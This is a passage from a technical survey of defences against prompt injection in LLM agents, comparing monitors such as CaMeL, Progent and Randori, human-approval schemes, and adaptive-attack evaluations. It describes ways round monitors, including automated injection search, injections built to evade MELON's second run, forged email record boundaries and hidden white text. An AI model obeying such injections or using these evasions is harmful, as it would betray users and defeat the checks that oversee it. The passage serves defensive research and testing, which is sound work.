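| Read a production log | Allow reads from that service's log folder | Which code to change next |
| Install a package named in a bug report | Allow packages on an approved list | What to do about unlisted packages |
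| Pay an emailed bill | Allow known payees, up to a set amount | Whether an amount below the limit is correct |

In the first two rows, a model can handle the remaining question, because its mistakes can't take the agent outside the rule. The unlisted package is harder, and Xiang and colleagues would leave that decision to a constrained judge or a person. Trinity would refuse the package unless the policy included a step for the user to confirm it, as one of Bhattarai and Vu's sample policies does for reading confidential data after untrusted input. The two approaches differ most when nobody is available to ask, because the judge could still allow the package while Trinity would refuse it.

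A sensible compromise is to have fixed rules limit how the plan can change, let a model choose within those limits, and refer anything outside them to a person. Kairos comes close to this design, and without its oracle it completed only about half as many AgentDojo tasks. But the oracle reads untrusted text, which Xiang and colleagues advise against, so this result isn't evidence that their more restricted judge would work as well.

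Neither position paper tests its proposal. Bhattarai and Vu set targets of less than 5% false-positive blocks and less than a 10% drop in task success. With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, DRIFT's completion rate was 23 percentage points below that of the undefended agent. DRIFT is a different system from Trinity, but the gap suggests those targets will be hard to meet on open-ended tasks.

### Ways to let a change through

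#### Typed values

The safest way to let untrusted content influence a plan is usually to restrict it to a narrow value type, like those described earlier. For example, a one-time password can be limited to six digits.

This also helps with an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the channels listed in a message from Bob. The user has already specified the actions, so only the colleague's details and the channel list are missing. A quarantined model can extract both. The monitor could limit the agent to inviting one person and adding her to existing channels. If Bob's message is untrusted, the user should still confirm the name, since a false one could lead the agent to invite a stranger.

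Typed values may be enough for many dynamic tasks. *AutoDojo* classifies only 12 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks as leaving the actions open. Another 30 leave parameters open, and 18 are fully specified. A fully specified request can still turn out to require a password, so the planner would also need permission to add a few standard steps, such as fetching a code from the bank's latest email.

Xiang and colleagues suggest having a model write a small checking program for each response. If a user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the program could accept only a number from the right cell of the revenue table and ignore all paragraphs. The model should write this program before it sees the page, since an attacker's text could otherwise influence the check. The method won't help when the agent has to learn a new action from the page, as with a setup guide.

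#### A list of instructions and their sources

When text has to contain instructions, Xiang and colleagues suggest having the model list the ones it intends to follow before acting on them. Ordinary code then matches each instruction against the trusted and untrusted text to find its source. The monitor can block instructions from untrusted sources or ask the user about them. It can also have the agent predict, before opening a source, whether that source should contain instructions. For example, the agent should probably expect them on a software library's "get started" page but not in a restaurant review.

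The list is the weak point, because an injection might make the model leave an instruction out, and a paraphrase could make the text matching fail. Xiang and colleagues reply that an order to hide an instruction is also an instruction, so the model should list it too. But that assumes the model lists its instructions faithfully, which is what the attacker is trying to prevent, so a separate check on the resulting action would still be necessary.

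#### A constrained judge

A judge that sees only a proposed change can assess relevance in a way that simple code can't. In the billing example, it could recognise that an address for searching invoices fits a request for sales figures. The judge never reads the documentation page, so instructions hidden there can reach it only if they fit inside the structured fields.

Plausible lies can still fool the judge. An attacker could publish a malicious package with a sensible name and recommend it in a bug report, and a proposed change to install it might look reasonable. Xiang and colleagues recognise this problem and point out that human developers also run untrusted code when they follow instructions for reproducing a bug. A builder can help by giving the judge facts from a trusted catalogue, such as the package's publisher and age, instead of the bug report's description.

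#### Endorsement

Endorsement is the most direct way to let an agent follow instructions in a file. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses it in Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES. Prudentia's planner receives the label of its own context and the policy for each tool. Before it opens a hidden variable, it is supposed to explain why it needs the text and list the calls it expects to make next.

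The agent can then ask the user to endorse the text, which keeps the agent's context trusted, or open the text without asking and accept tighter limits on later actions. Asking makes sense if consequential tool calls will follow, but would interrupt the user for no reason if the agent only needs to write a summary.

Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten to-do items, each of which needs a consequential call. Endorsement lets the user answer one question instead of approving all ten calls separately.

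The drawback is that endorsement covers the whole email, so if an attacker has added an eleventh item, the agent may treat that as trusted too. The user might not see the added item. Bhattarai and Vu describe attacks that hide white text on a white background, where only the model will read it. An endorsement screen should therefore show the plain text that the model will receive, not the formatted email.

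Attacks on Garby and colleagues' Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and both also came through endorsed data. This low failure rate comes from one set of tasks and wouldn't hold for an agent that endorsed every document it opened.

### Approving a tool or approving a call

Human approval can be as loose as endorsement if it doesn't specify what the user is approving. In the Tool Approval version of Dongol's example, described earlier, Alice's consent to a reply covers the next email, whatever it contains. The Call Approval version limits her consent to the exact arguments she saw.

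Suppose that under Call Approval, Alice approves the reply "Tuesday", and an injection tries to send a private value, s, just before the planned reply:

| Value of s | Injected call | Planned reply | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything except "Tuesday" | Refused | Sent | "Tuesday", at the planned step |
| "Tuesday" | Sent | Refused, because the approval is used up | "Tuesday", one step early |

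An attacker who sees only the contents and order of messages can't tell these cases apart, so Call Approval satisfies relative security against that attacker. Under Call Approval, only the timing of messages reveals a match, whereas Tool Approval can disclose s outright. Sending every approved message at a fixed time would probably remove the timing leak, as long as the delay didn't depend on whether the injected call had succeeded.

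When a plan changes, the request for approval should be specific enough for the user to check and the monitor to enforce. A request to pay £120 to a named account meets this standard, while a request to "allow payments" leaves the payee and amount open. For a package, the approval should name the exact version and source, since the name alone could later refer to different code.

The user could approve the exact calls for all ten tasks at once. A quarantined model would turn the to-do email into a list of proposed calls, and the monitor would allow only those calls after the user approved them. If hidden text in the email had added a payment, it would appear on the list as an eleventh item. This is less convenient if later calls depend on earlier results, because the agent would have to ask again once those results supplied the missing arguments.

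In Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues have users approve each call that would release private information. They decided against asking users to declassify data in general because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. A user may be happy to send a medical report to a doctor but not to an employer, so approval should cover the recipient as well as the report.

### How often the agent has to ask

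Frequent requests for approval defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. In their paper, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, Kolluri and colleagues propose two ways to measure the burden. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of times a person has to intervene across the tasks the agent completes. TCR@k is the task completion rate when the agent may ask for help at most k times per task:

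TCR@k = tasks completed with no more than k interventions / all tasks

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes one without help, another after one request and a third after three requests, but fails the fourth. Its load is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. Its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50% and its TCR@3 is 75%.

These measures show that earlier research made an unfair comparison. Evaluations of systems such as CaMeL and FIDES typically counted a task as failed if the monitor blocked a necessary action, and compared that result with an undefended agent that could take any action without permission. But many agents already ask before doing anything consequential. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, can read without asking but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. A monitor that can show that some of those calls are safe may reduce the number the user has to approve.

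On AgentDojo, basic label checks reduced interventions by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. Prudentia reduced them by a factor of up to 1.9, and its completion rate with no interventions was up to 9% higher than that of FIDES. On the WASP benchmark, Prudentia needed no interventions, but none of WASP's tasks require planning based on untrusted data. The AgentDojo figures are best cases, and few of its tasks need replanning, so an agent that mostly debugs or follows documents will probably need interventions more often.

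Load can also be misleading on its own, because it excludes failed tasks. An agent that gave up on every difficult request would have a low load, so a builder needs to report the completion rate alongside it. The number of questions doesn't measure how hard they are to answer. Checking one long email for a hidden instruction may take more effort than approving three short calls.

Xiang and colleagues suggest asking more questions at the start of a task and learning the user's preferences over time. That could reduce interruptions, but a learned preference shouldn't count as standing permission unless the user agrees. For example, someone who has approved three payments to a supplier may still want to check the fourth.

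The largest gap in the evidence is how well people make these decisions. Kolluri and colleagues measured load without attacks and assumed that users would approve every call needed to complete a task. A test of human approval should also include calls that the user ought to refuse, such as a payment to a changed bank account among several ordinary payments, and count how many the user approves by mistake.

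## Testing the monitor against adaptive attackers

Most published attack success rates for monitors come from fixed lists of injections. A low rate shows that the monitor stops most injections on the list, but it is weak evidence that the monitor would stop an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and revises the attack after each failure.

### Twelve broken defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. The original papers had reported attack success near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

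Their main attack on agents is an automated search. A language model reads earlier injections and the agent's responses, then proposes new ones. A second model scores each attempt from 1 to 10, and the search builds on the best and most varied attempts, with up to 800 queries to the agent. On 80 AgentDojo cases, it did far better than the benchmark's standard injection:

| Agent | Standard injection | Search | Median queries to succeed |
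|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The medians cover only the cases where the search succeeded. GPT-5 Mini looked perfectly safe against the standard injection even though it had no defence.

Attacks succeed more often when the attacker knows the monitor's design. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence. Given MELON's paper and code, it produced injections that take effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

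Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%.

The twelve defences belong to four families:

- *Prompting* defences reword the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.
- *Training* defences fine-tune the model on known attacks.
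- *Filtering* defences, such as PIGuard, use a separate model to detect malicious text.
- *Secret-knowledge* defences, such as MELON, rely on a hidden test that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate.

None of the defenses Nasr and colleagues tested is an architectural gate that fixes the plan in advance or checks where data came from. They skipped CaMeL and similar systems because these finish planning before they read the attacker's text, so the design itself would block the attack in most of the test cases. They recommend testing such systems on tasks where the next step depends on untrusted data. Their results therefore don't show whether monitors withstand adaptive attacks.

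### What zero successes can prove

f-secure's InjecAgent result, with no successful attacks in 1,054 cases, shows how little a count can establish by itself. Suppose the cases are independent trials, each with the same success probability p. The chance of seeing no successes is then (1 − p)¹⁰⁵⁴. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1054) ≈ 0.0028

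The result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.28% per attempt. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0028)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.94

The true success rate could be zero, and f-secure's design gives good reason to expect that here, because its planner never received the injections. The count adds little further evidence. A tester relying on the count alone would need about 58,400 independent trials without a success to show that the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is at most 5%.

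The trials are not really independent either. InjecAgent combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. If the outcome depended only on the attacker's instruction, the benchmark would contain 62 independent trials rather than 1,054, and the upper bound would be 4.7%. Garby and colleagues allow for this in their tests. Their agent, Randori, stopped all 141 attacks in the harder of two categories with two of its three models. These were 47 pairs of task and attack, each run three times, so Garby and colleagues claim only that the resistance rate lies between 92.4% and 100%. Treating all 141 runs as independent would raise the lower limit to about 97.3%.

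Dependence between attempts can also make repeated attacks less effective than the formula predicts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty et al.) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the formula would give 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The actual rates are probably lower because almost every injection fails in some cases, while in others one succeeds within a few attempts.

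The upper bound also depends on a more basic assumption, that future attacks are drawn at random from the same population as the tested ones. An adaptive attacker violates it by looking for injections that the test omitted, learning from refusals and repeating whatever works. This matters especially for a monitor with a fixed rule. If one tool's confirmation message contains text written by strangers but is labelled as trusted, attacks through that tool may succeed nearly every time, even after thousands of attacks through other tools have failed.

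### Progent against an attacker who knows the design

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an adaptive attack in June 2026. The attack targets the language model that writes Progent's policy and updates it during a task. It presents the harmful action as a routine step that the user has already authorised.

The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and as the policy writer. It covered the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo suites, combined with every injection goal in the suite. These are the average attack success rates over three runs:

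| Suite | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack may have been weak, since on average it did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise made the injection less forceful, so the agent obeyed it less often. The success rate therefore doesn't distinguish injections that Progent blocked from those the agent ignored.

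In the banking suite, the adaptive attack succeeded more often than the standard one. The paper dismisses the rise as within one standard deviation, but the rise is 1.8 percentage points, larger than either standard deviation (0.7 and 1.3). Both success rates are still low. The workspace suite adds no evidence about Progent, because the agent ignored those injections even without a defence.

The study has other considerable limits. It tested one weak model with one hand-written attack template and has not been peer reviewed. The three runs repeated the same tasks with the model's randomness set to zero, so their close agreement shows that the result is repeatable, not that a different attack would fail. The authors' company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools of this kind. Progent's developers earlier reported that adaptive attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time,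 which is consistent with the new figures.

Under the standard attack, the agent completed 45.2% of tasks without a defence and 27.1% with Progent. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

*AutoDojo* tests Progent against an attacker that optimises its injections. A language model keeps a ranked list of past attempts, analyses why they succeeded or failed, and writes a new one. On a GPT-4o-mini agent, another defence, PIGuard, blocked all the fixed attacks but let through 28.0% of the optimised ones. Of the five defences that kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, only Progent also withstood the optimised attacks.

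This attacker sees only whether each injection succeeds and doesn't know which defence the agent uses. Narisetty and colleagues' attacker knows the defence but doesn't optimise. A stronger test of Progent would use an attacker that knows the defence and optimises its injections against it.

### Newer tests of CaMeL

Researchers have tested CaMeL less against adaptive attacks. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, leaves CaMeL outside its threat model for much the same reason that Nasr and colleagues did not test it. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet produced a systematic, independent evaluation, using adaptive attacks, of defences that check actions outside the model. The zero for FIDES described earlier also came from AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

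The most informative new attack on CaMeL uses false data. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the attacker imitates the punctuation that separates one record from the next. The email tool treats those characters as ordinary text in the body of one message, but the model may interpret them as the start of a second email from a trusted sender. A conventional parser would reject inexact punctuation, but a model often accepts it, even after the tool has escaped the special characters.

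These attacks target defences that separate instructions from data but don't separate trusted data from untrusted data. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.2, they succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal policies, but never against its strict mode, which also tracks implicit flows. Against the other defences they succeeded between 22.2% and 50.0% of the time, although ordinary injected instructions had succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases. A near-zero success rate for injected instructions therefore doesn't show that a defence will stop these attacks.

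Attack success can also be low because an agent fails most of its tasks and seldom reaches the action the attacker wants to corrupt. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests attacks that tamper with the user's own task instead of replacing it. Attack success against CaMeL stayed between 1.0% and 1.7% across the models and attack types, but CaMeL completed only 13.3% of tasks when there was no attack. Progent completed 74.9% of tasks, and attack success against it ranged from 9.8% to 24.8%. These attacks may not have been adaptive, so a determined attacker could succeed more often against either system.

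Two further benchmarks show why a report has to specify the exact configuration tested. *MetaPI* (2026) ran CaMeL with a policy engine that allows every tool call, so all the protection came from writing the plan first. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that work through a command shell. In nine of ten comparisons, the attack success rate was statistically indistinguishable from the rate without a defence. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, but a builder who moves a monitor to a new kind of agent can't assume its old score still applies.

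### Randori and CaMeL on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues tested Randori and CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking suite, which has 16 user tasks and nine attacks per task. They ran every combination three times. For CaMeL, the attack figures cover only the runs that finished:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
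| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Policy checks stopped the few attacks that had got past CaMeL's fixed plan, but they cut the number of completed tasks nearly in half. Randori enforced its label rules in every run and still completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, partly because Randori's plan can endorse untrusted data in advance. Without endorsement, Randori completed 30 tasks with Qwen3.7-plus and 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

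Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, which makes Randori look better tested than it is. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool or file that the plan would never use, so writing the plan first normally stops the attack. The remaining 47 pairs account for 423 runs. Both successes came from a single pair, in which the user asks the agent to pay as a file instructs and the attacker replaces the file's contents. With GPT-5.2, that attack worked in two of three runs. An attacker who knew the design would try it first.

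CaMeL without policy checks had a related failure. For a task that asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, the planner wrote a loop that could carry out instructions for any tool. Although the program was fixed in advance, whoever wrote the file could choose what it did. This failure accounts for two of the five successful attacks on CaMeL.

All these runs used AgentDojo's existing attacks. The results are useful for comparing the two designs under the same conditions, but they don't measure how well either would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

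### A procedure for testing a monitor

#### Give the attacker the design

The attacker should have the monitor's code, its policies and label settings, the prompt templates and the list of tools. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of any defence, and they advise developers to try to break their own defence by hand. Automated searches need more feedback than whether each attempt succeeded or failed, so the tester should also record how far each attempt got, such as whether the attacker's text reached the planner.

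A person should confirm each apparent success, because an attack can score well without testing the defence. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which worked because models tend to echo repeated text.

The tester should also measure the monitor without help from the model. One way is to replace the quarantined model with a program that returns whatever the attacker chooses, within the permitted type. If the planner can read untrusted text, the tester can also let the attacker choose the planner's proposed calls. A monitor that prevents harm under these conditions doesn't depend on the model to resist the attack. In tests with a real model, the tester should log separately whether the model proposed the harmful call and whether the monitor refused it. Such a log would have shown whether the attacks failed because of Progent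 or because of the small Qwen model.

#### Attack each route separately

A single attack success rate can hide a weak component behind several strong ones. The tester should therefore attack labels, failures, values and replanning one at a time:

| Target | What the attacker controls | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Forwarded text, forged record boundaries, stored results, requests passed between agents | Untrusted content gets a trusted label |
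| Failures | Whether a step fails, how many results a search returns | Untrusted content changes which steps the agent takes |
| Values | Prices, recipients and item numbers of the permitted type | The agent takes an action the user would have refused |
| Replanning | Error messages, documentation, the text of an approval request | The agent gains a permission it shouldn't have |

Narisetty and colleagues propose a similar division, with separate attacks on provenance, the user's endorsements and side channels. Tests of the labels should include attacks on the agent-to-agent hand-offs that Peters-Gill and colleagues exploited. Tests of the values should include branch steering and attacks on any extra models that check the screen, such as those in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*.

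Attacks that work by causing failures need a different kind of test, because they may not produce any obviously harmful call. The tester can run the same request many times with each of two versions of the untrusted data, keeping the trusted data the same, and compare how often each trace occurs. In the spreadsheet example, a broken converter and two attempts raised the probability of emailing the original file from 0.30 to 0.51. About 85 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Smaller effects need many more runs, and finding no difference doesn't prove that the probabilities are equal.

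Tests of replanning should have real users approve or refuse the proposed changes, because a script that approves everything simulates only the least careful user.

#### Measure usefulness with the same settings

The security and usefulness tests must use the same labels and policies, but f-secure's tests did not. A good report gives the attack success rate, the share of tasks completed with and without attacks, the number of approval requests, and the time and model calls the monitor adds.

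The tasks matter as much as the settings. The test should include tasks whose next step depends on untrusted data, as Nasr and colleagues suggest. AgentDyn includes some, and a builder can add requests from the agent's own users.

### Checking the assumptions behind a proof

A proof covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but only if the deployed agent matches the model in the proof. Dongol lists seven assumptions that a deployment must satisfy before the framework's theorems apply. The checks in the last column are suggestions for testing each one:

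| Assumption | What it requires | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | Trusted code runs the plan, and the model can't skip or alter its steps | Have the model return malformed and out-of-order steps |
| Complete mediation | Every tool call and every untrusted read passes through the monitor, which handles them one by one | List every route out of the agent, including scripts, and send several calls at once |
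| Mediated reads | Untrusted content enters the model's context only after the monitor allows the read | Refuse a read and search the model's input for the content |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect the attacker can see | Compare replies, logs and network traffic after allowed and refused calls |
| Limited observation | The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Check whether displaying an answer loads an image or contacts a server |
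| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted content | Plant a marker in one session and look for its influence in the next |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to any source that the plan treats as trusted | Try to alter each source from an outsider's account |

According to Dongol, a test environment such as AgentDojo's satisfies complete mediation and mediated reads because it can check every call and read before carrying it out. A product built around the same monitor may not satisfy them, for example if the agent also has a browser that the monitor doesn't control. Memory that carries retrieved text from one session to the next violates the fresh-sessions assumption. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders isn't a trusted channel, even though it belongs to the user.

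If an assumption fails, the builder can change the deployment or look for a theorem that doesn't depend on it. For example, a builder whose agent shows error messages should use the stronger attacker in Dongol's framework, who can see which requests the monitor refuses, in the proof.

The audit also has to cover the proof's assumptions about the model. The fence theorem, for example, assumes that the model follows injections on a fixed schedule, but real models respond to a refused call by trying something else. An attacker can exploit this with an injection that takes effect only after a particular call fails, so the adaptive tests should include such injections even when the fence theorem appears to cover the design.
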